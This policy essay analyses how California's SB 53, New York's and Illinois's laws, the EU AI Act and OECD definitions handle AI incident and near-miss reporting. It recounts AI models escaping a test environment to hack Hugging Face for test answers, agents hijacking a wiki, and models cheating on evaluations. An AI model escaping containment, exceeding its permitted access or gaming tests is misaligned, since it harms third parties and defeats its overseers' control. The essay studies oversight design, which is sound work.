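Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. SB 53 requires a report only once the company has this information, which is the kind that reports are supposed to produce. The objection is strong because the company also makes the first judgement on each condition and may prefer not to report.

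Some condition about risk is still useful, because a duty to report every deceptive attempt to evade monitoring could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. But a lower threshold, such as a reasonable suspicion of increased risk, would also filter out trivial cases, and a company could meet it before finishing its investigation.

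### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The shorter deadline addresses potential harm only when the event is already a critical safety incident. If a thief steals a model's weights and threatens to use them to attack a hospital the next morning, people are in imminent danger, but SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the police, because the theft has not yet injured anyone. Most companies presumably would tell them anyway. The 24-hour rule can protect people before the first injury only when the incident is one of deception.

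The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas the EU's code requires regular updates.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. All reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. Johnson (2025) points out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved.

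A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law's penalty clause does not mention them.

### How the drafters narrowed the definition

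SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The definition in an early version of SB 53 covered much more potential harm than the one in the final law. That early definition appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

| | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
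| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | No condition about risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Source of a catastrophe | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
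| Cyberattacks by a model | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |

Under the July wording, the developer in the earlier example would have had to report the theft of its weights in January, nine months before the patient died. When a model wiped a hundred companies' records, its developer would also have had to report it, because loss of control then included damage to property.

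The committee's analysis of 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that lawmakers made in response to the bill's opponents. One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that were to begin in 2030.

The analysis does not record who asked for the change to the definition. At the time, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

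The July wording was too broad because it covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights. An employee who opened the wrong folder could have triggered a report to the attorney general. Lawmakers could have excluded such cases by limiting the rule to outsiders or to the theft of a usable copy. Instead they required an injury, which also excludes a hostile government's theft of a complete frontier model if nobody has yet been hurt.

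Only the casualty threshold moved the other way. Lowering it from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50 made more disasters count as catastrophic, but it makes little difference to a duty to report, because the authorities would hardly miss an attack that killed or seriously injured 60 people.

The law's whistleblower protections contain a second definition of a critical safety incident. It is almost the same as the first, except that a theft of model weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not affect what companies must report. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft.

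The protections cover potential harm. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew that someone had stolen a model's weights might be able to report the danger, even though the company had no duty to report the theft.

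### Risk summaries, a separate channel for potential harm

SB 53 deals with most potential harm outside its incident rules. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing.

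Internal use matters because a company's staff often work with models more capable than any the public can buy, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A model may write code or run experiments inside the company months before its release. The summaries can cover the danger from such a model before anything has gone wrong.

A risk by itself involves no event from which to count a reporting deadline, so the summaries are due every quarter instead. The drawback is that they can be slow to report a near miss. If a model nearly escapes its developer's control on 2 January, a quarterly summary might not mention it until the end of March, and then only if the company's assessment includes it, since the law does not require the summaries to list near misses.

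The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so a flaw that could kill ten people falls outside them, however likely it is to do so. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without minimum requirements for the assessment, gives companies a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing the risks of internal use. They can face a penalty for not following their framework, but each company writes its own.

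The July 2025 version would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites. Under the final law, they send confidential summaries to the emergency office, Cal OES, which must limit access to staff who need to know. The office's submissions page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists the summaries separately from critical safety incidents.

The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the same clause does not mention the summaries. This omission may be a serious limitation, because a summary could contain the earliest sign of a danger to national security. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in some state laws, and argue that this kind of information is much less useful if it stays inside a state agency.

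A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The public can therefore read something about the potential harm from released models, but not from models that only the company's staff use.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished amending SB 53. New York's bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the bill's definition of a safety incident referred to this threshold.

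In this version of the bill, the threshold of 100 people hurt described how severe the possible harm had to be, and a company could have to report before that harm occurred. ITPro describes the bill as requiring reports of potential risks of serious harm, even before an incident. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bill's reporting triggers, including unauthorised access to model weights, were similar to those in California's bill at the time.

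New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law, which would help answer complaints about a "patchwork" of state rules. The final, amended version did move closer to California's law by adopting its definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

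The change lets companies judge an event under one definition instead of two. It also means New York's law no longer covers the theft of a model's weights unless someone has died or been injured. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has since adopted the same definition in SB 315. An event that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside all three states' definitions. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them.

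### Amendments and federal law

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier developers and frontier models every year, starting by January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to revisit that on its own initiative.

California has not changed the definition since the Hugging Face breach, but pressure to do so has grown:

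- In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
- In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports.
- In November the resulting recommendations included wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
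- On 7 December a member of the state assembly introduced AB 1, which would revise and rename SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

Newsom also signed two related laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither is mainly about incident reporting.

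Federal law could make much of this irrelevant. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. No federal law had preempted it by late November 2026, but several proposals would. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

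The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary names all three state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that the July 2026 text did not tie the override to the bill's own reporting duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place.

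SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Developers can then comply by following it instead, even if it doesn't require them to send reports to California. If the federal government adopted a rule that covered near misses, a developer could choose to follow it in place of SB 53, and California might learn less about incidents than it does now, even though the federal government would learn more.

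## One event under several definitions: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models left the test environment and, to get the answers to the test, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told them to do this. Arnold and Llerena describe the result as limited financial harm and no physical injury. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models downloaded four private code repositories.

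The breach is a hard case because it did little harm, mainly to one company, but the same behaviour could have done far more damage elsewhere.

### Security standards and the OECD's monitor

The breach is easy to classify under some definitions. Under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27035-1, Hugging Face had an incident because an intruder in its systems can harm its assets. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the breach would not be a near miss, because private code had lost its confidentiality. The breach also fits the US agencies' later definition of a control incident, since the models undermined their operator's limits without being told to.

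By contrast, the breach probably caused no harm under the product-safety standards ISO 26262 and Guide 51, because nobody was hurt and copying a file leaves the original intact.

The OECD's monitor labels the breach an AI incident in its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. The entry includes an AI-generated explanation and a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view. According to the explanation, the attack "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". That is doubtful, because although many AI developers rely on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical in the way that a power grid is. The explanation also equates compromising a system with disrupting it, but intruders can copy files from a system that keeps working normally, and the entry mentions no outage.

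Harm to property fits better, because the OECD counts the cost of dealing with the intrusion and any damage to Hugging Face's reputation as harm to property. The harm types listed in the entry, "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", also support this classification. Copying the code might also count as a violation of rights, which for the OECD includes breaches of intellectual property law.

The monitor therefore seems to use the right label for the wrong reason. The error would still mislead anyone using it to count attacks on critical infrastructure.

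### The state laws

Only California's law could have applied in July 2026, because New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). But the analysis would be much the same under all three.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach falls outside three of the definition's four categories because the harm they require did not occur. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The breach was also far below the thresholds for a catastrophe.

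The remaining question is whether the models deceived their developer. They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. Arnold and Llerena also offer a more innocent reading, that the models simply used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote, in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

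Later evidence has not settled this. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes an August talk by two OpenAI employees. The models seem to have recognised, in parts of their recorded reasoning, that their actions were illegitimate, but concealment was not the main problem, and a model can knowingly break a rule without deceiving anyone about it.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that OpenAI designed it to include an attack on a real company.

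The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They accept that a model's ability to hack on its own makes its actions more dangerous, but say that most improvements in capability do too. They also find the breach far removed from the mass casualties the law addresses.

One could reasonably reply that the breach was evidence of more than capability, because it showed that OpenAI's containment could fail and that its models would attack a bystander for a test result. Both facts bear directly on the chance of a catastrophe. But the law still requires deception, which a regulator would have to prove first.

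GovAI notes that California officials concluded the breach did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it so far.

### Was it a serious incident in the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the Commission's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The two points in dispute are whether the breach was a serious incident and whether the reporting duty covers models that are still being tested.

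Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody was hurt. Even if Hugging Face is critical infrastructure, there is no sign of an irreversible disruption. Hugging Face could still use its code, so any damage to property was not serious under the Commission's draft guidance. The copying may have infringed copyright, but four repositories fall short of the large-scale interference with fundamental rights that the draft requires. The draft was written for high-risk systems, so it is only a rough guide here, but the breach was probably not a serious incident on the Act's wording alone.

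The case for a duty to report is stronger under the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed in full. The code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches is broad enough to cover attacks by a company's model as well as attacks on the company. Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, according to Fischer and Presta, but the guidance is not binding.

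By signing the code, OpenAI had committed itself to reporting a breach like this one if it was "serious", a term the code does not define. A company that had not signed could have left the breach unreported and argued that the Act's list of four harms is complete.

### Does the duty reach a model under test?

Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as covering only models already on the market.

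Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also supports this view, stating that the Act should not apply to product-oriented testing before a model's release. The European Commission's web page *Scope and objectives* gives a similar account. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. If so, an unreleased model might not count as a general-purpose model, and duties on general-purpose models would then not apply to it.

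The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews interview in which an unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

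The Commission has the better argument about the exemption's purpose, which is to protect research. An attack on another company is not research, even if it starts during a test. Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of Recital 25, which makes the exemption depend on whether a model has been released, not on where its effects are felt.

The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. This rule works well for a model that the company eventually sells. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that these early duties apply to models the Act already covers, and treats whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company as a separate question. If it does not, a company's duty to report a breach could depend on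 whether it later decides to sell the model.

Pistillo argues that the Act can apply once a company's staff start using a model internally, but arguably not to earlier testing or to models built and used solely for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the breach. That description puts the model close to both exclusions Pistillo identifies.

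OpenAI may have had a duty to report the breach because of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, and its part in the breach could be enough to trigger that duty.

The Commission seems to regard such reports as compulsory. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. No court has yet ruled on this interpretation.

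### The regulatory response

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that by 1 August the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August and allowed an outside investigation.

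The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, to more than 30 providers. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not trust the existing reports to be complete.

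The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Even a formal case might not settle whether the breach was a serious incident that had to be reported. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could fine a company for that failure alone.

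The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. Neither the demand nor the lawsuit depends on how a reporting law defines an incident.

### Changing the facts

**The models leave the test environment but reach no outside system.** Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, because nobody outside has suffered harm. It is still a control incident. Under the EU's code it is probably a near miss, so the five-day deadline does not apply. Even if the EU counted near misses as serious incidents, the testing exemption could still exclude this one. The Commission official's argument about testing would not overcome the exemption, because the escape had no effect on the EU market.

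**The models enter an outside system but alter nothing.** Suppose they read a few files at Hugging Face and leave. The company's engineers might still spend a week finding out what happened. The OECD sets no minimum for financial harm, so the cost of the engineers' time alone could make the event an incident. By the same reasoning, almost any break-in that the victim notices could be one. If the files contained personal data, the event might also infringe people's rights. Whether it met California's definition would still depend on deception.

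In a similar real case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. They altered the site but stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI nevertheless reported the event to the Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that it does not obviously meet the Act's test. Hennis points out that the code makes it easier to report doubtful cases by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a broader definition alone would not have produced an earlier report.

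**They interrupt a hospital's service.** Suppose the hospital's computers are down for three hours, staff switch to paper and no patient is harmed. The outage now fits the OECD's category of critical infrastructure well, so it is an incident under the OECD's definition. It is still not a serious incident under Article 3(49), because the hospital recovers. California would not require a report either, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The answers change if the outage delays an operation and a patient suffers permanent injury.

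The table compares these versions with the actual breach. The two EU rows assume that the testing exemption does not apply.

| Definition | Leaves the test environment only | Enters a system, alters nothing | The actual breach | Hospital outage, nobody hurt | Hospital outage, patient permanently injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27035-1 | Arguably an incident for OpenAI | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident |
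| US agencies' guidance on agents | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Incident if the victim bears a cost | Incident | Incident | Serious incident |
| State laws | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies | Doubtful | Only if the deception clause applies | Report, as a loss of control that caused injury |
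| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Not a serious incident | Probably not, unless it infringes rights | Probably not | Not if the hospital recovers fully | Serious incident |
| EU code of practice | Probably a near miss, no report | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Report |

If a patient in the last version tripped in the confusion and only bruised an arm, California's law could still require a report, but Article 3(49) of the EU Act would not cover the injury.

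## Whether potential harm should have to be reported

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. The case for such a duty rests on three premises:

- Events that harm nobody often have the same causes as events that do.
- They happen much more often.
- Authorities that hear only of deaths and serious injuries learn of a danger too late.

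If these premises are true, authorities should want to know about at least some events that harmed nobody. The argument for requiring companies to report them also depends on too few companies doing so voluntarily.

### Shared causes

In the triage example, the near miss and the heart attack have the same causes, so an engineer who investigates either one will find the same flaw.

Evidence from real industries gives weaker support. Wei and Heim credit NASA's confidential aviation reporting system with revealing information that no other source had. It is harder to show that such information prevents accidents, and Woodier found only limited evidence that it does.

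The most frequent near misses may also have little in common with the worst accidents. A hospital learns little about why a surgeon operated on the wrong patient by studying a thousand late doses of painkiller. Similarly, a thousand chatbot answers with wrong dates are poor evidence of whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

Gomez and colleagues list Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, among the precedents for using near misses as warnings, but banks can sort their near misses more easily. A bank that sends €5 million to the wrong account and recovers it knows how much it nearly lost, so it can rank its near misses by amount and ignore the small ones. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed.

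In one respect the premise is stronger for AI than for aviation. All the hospitals that run one version of the triage tool have the same flaw, so a near miss at one is evidence about all of them, whereas two pilots may make the same mistake for different reasons.

Finding the cause can be much harder, though. Wei and Heim point out that engineers can patch a security hole, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A near miss may show that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment without showing why. A one-page report could prompt an investigation into the cause but not replace it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, thinks a proper investigation would need outside researchers to run the models themselves, read full transcripts and search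 the training data, which could take weeks or months.

### How often nothing happens

The best numbers come from medicine. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, there were between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one. Another estimate they cite is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. These figures differ so much that the ratio probably depends heavily on what people count as a near miss and what they record.

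Even a modest ratio brings earlier warning. The invented figures for the triage tool were 20 harms and 180 near misses a year among 200,000 patients. A single hospital with 10,000 of those patients can expect one harm and nine near misses a year. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing none in the first three months is:

- for harms, e^(−1/4), or about 78%
- for near misses, e^(−9/4), or about 11%

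So a hospital that records only harm will probably learn nothing about the flaw in the first three months. If it also records near misses, it will probably have at least one to investigate, as long as staff recognise them.

For AI agents, the fullest public count is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The cases come from three places:

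| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Public documents, mostly describing real use | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

One official could read 44 reports in a few days. But the list is a selection, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. For the first group, METR chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

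According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found six in which a model had reached the real systems of an outside organisation. That is roughly one run in 23,500. At that rate, a duty to report such escapes would produce only a handful of reports, but a duty to report every attempt to cheat would produce many more.

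### Who finds out, and when

The case for early reports is strongest when a company can see a danger that would harm someone else. Gomez and colleagues observe that almost no one but developers can see the early signs of most AI incidents, and that developers have the least incentive to report them. The theft of a model's weights is the clearest example, since the developer may never learn of any harm that follows.

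Public health rules have long required countries to report potential harm. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Four diseases, including smallpox, must always be reported. A single case of smallpox is already actual harm, but the duty to report it exists to protect people who have not yet caught it.

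Early notice is most valuable when the later harm would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues draw on a result in environmental economics by Arrow and Fisher (1974), who showed that keeping other options open is valuable in itself when an action may do irreversible damage and its consequences are uncertain. Applying this to the first hours of an incident, Gomez and colleagues say responders should assume the worst outcome consistent with the evidence and revise that assumption later. The argument is stronger for stolen model weights, which nobody can recall once copies have spread, than for a wrong triage score that a nurse has already corrected.

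A company can't report a problem until it has detected it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face breach to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Automated monitoring misses many incidents elsewhere too. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A government that wants early warnings may have to require companies to look for problems as well as report them.

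### Would companies report by choice?

NASA's aviation reporting system is the usual evidence that AI developers would report potential harm voluntarily. But pilots value its protection from penalties because the regulator could otherwise punish them. Most AI developers face few rules that a regulator could punish them for breaking, so immunity would give them less reason to report.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer. Experience on the railroads supports their doubt, since few railroads joined the scheme and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers also compete fiercely and guard details of their models and training data. Several of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

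By contrast, participants in the OECD's workshops suggested that a mandatory reporting scheme could discourage companies from reporting on themselves and so might capture near misses less well, according to Perset and colleagues. This is plausible, because a company that has to report may send the minimum and treat every doubtful case as outside the definition.

But it was a prediction, and the companies consulted in the OECD's work included Google and Microsoft, which could be subject to a mandate. There is some contrary evidence from medicine. American manufacturers must report malfunctions of medical devices, and by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, these compulsory reports make up 90% of the regulator's central database. This shows that a mandate need not stop companies from reporting, though not that they report every malfunction.

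The workshop participants also expected most reports to come from people whom AI had harmed. A near miss harms no one, so the authority has to learn about it from the company or from an employee willing to speak up. Participants wanted protected channels for whistleblowers.

As Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, the EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", under which staff are not punished for honest mistakes, and requires identifying details to be removed. The workshops' concern is therefore a good reason to design a mandate carefully, but only a weak argument against having one.

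### The lack of an objective threshold

Nobody has found a natural boundary for potential harm, as the OECD's experts discovered with near misses. Definitions of actual harm are also imprecise, as the disputes over "serious" in the EU AI Act show. Companies in sectors such as energy and banking already have to judge potential harm quickly. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss. The company must then give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

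Potential harm is easier to assess under NIS2 in one respect, because a power company knows what its own network does, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know what its customers use the answers for. The objection is therefore strong against a duty to report anything that "could plausibly" cause harm, but much weaker against a duty that names the events to report or sets questions that an official can answer, as the health regulations do.

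### A flood of trivial reports

Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty may burden both the companies and the authorities, particularly if people have to read every report. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports of harm a year, and 300 reports of near misses for each:

100 × 300 = 30,000 reports

At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, the working year of about six people. A national regulator could manage that.

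The authority could not handle reports about consumer chatbots in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave 4 million harmful or inadequate responses about self-harm in 2025, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take more than 1.3 million hours. Language models could do the first sorting, as they already do for the OECD's monitor. But these responses are one persistent problem, and a monthly total with a sample of cases would be more informative than 4 million separate reports.

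Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, nevertheless propose compulsory reporting, and Sidhu and colleagues cite them as favouring reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Reports of small events could reveal a harm that is serious in total even though each case looks trivial. But the authority needs good counts more than individual reports for that purpose.

Many governments are not ready to handle reports of either actual or potential harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

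### Legal exposure

A report of a near miss shows that the company knew of a danger on a certain date. If the same flaw injures someone a year later, the victim's lawyer will want to use that report against the company.

The usual reply is to protect the person who reports. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since these caused no harm. This protection would not block any victim's claim, because a near miss has no victim.

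*Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring aviation's principles into the EU AI Act. Reporting would be separate from liability, and independent bodies would investigate. In American aviation, one agency regulates airlines and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

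Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation because there are many pilots but only a few frontier developers. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a rare combination of fine categories can identify the company, while coarse categories lose the differences that make incidents worth comparing. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about models that attacked an AI platform to steal test answers would not have hidden the company's identity.

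Aviation's protections also mainly cover individuals, such as a tired pilot. Extending them to a large company is more controversial, and Wei and Heim mention the risk that a regulator this friendly with industry would end up serving it. A reasonable compromise would bar the authority from fining a company over a near miss it reported promptly, but let later victims use other evidence to prove what the company knew.

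### A reason not to look

If a company's duty to report begins only when it learns of a near miss, it can avoid the duty by not looking for near misses, since those it doesn't look for will usually stay hidden. A company can also avoid learning of actual harm, but less easily, because victims complain and journalists investigate.

METR's list shows how disclosing more can make a company look worse. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend partly on what each company chooses to publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would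 reduce that disadvantage.

They suggest three further remedies. The law can set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping them. It can let companies combine and anonymise their reports. It can also ask for reports at regular intervals instead of before each release, when companies have a reason to rush.

Minimum requirements for monitoring also look feasible. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A regulator could require that monitoring and then question any large developer that reported no near misses.

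### Four designs

Reports of harm are commonly compulsory, and reports of near misses voluntary, in the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, which include nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, dams, aviation and rail. One system often takes both kinds of report, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that businesses are typically required to report, while users and the public may do so if they wish.

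For the triage tool, the heart attack at stage 3 would have to be reported, while reporting the flaw and the near miss would be voluntary. The value of voluntary reporting would depend heavily on who can do it. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups such as dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. A similar scheme for hospitals would let the nurse report the wrong score herself, which matters because the tool's maker may never hear of it. The design is inexpensive and needs no precise definition of a near miss. Its weakness is that companies have the most reason to withhold the most alarming near misses.

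Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. They suggest including information that is unexpected, that points to advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that shows a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified easily. They think the category can be broad because the first report would be short.

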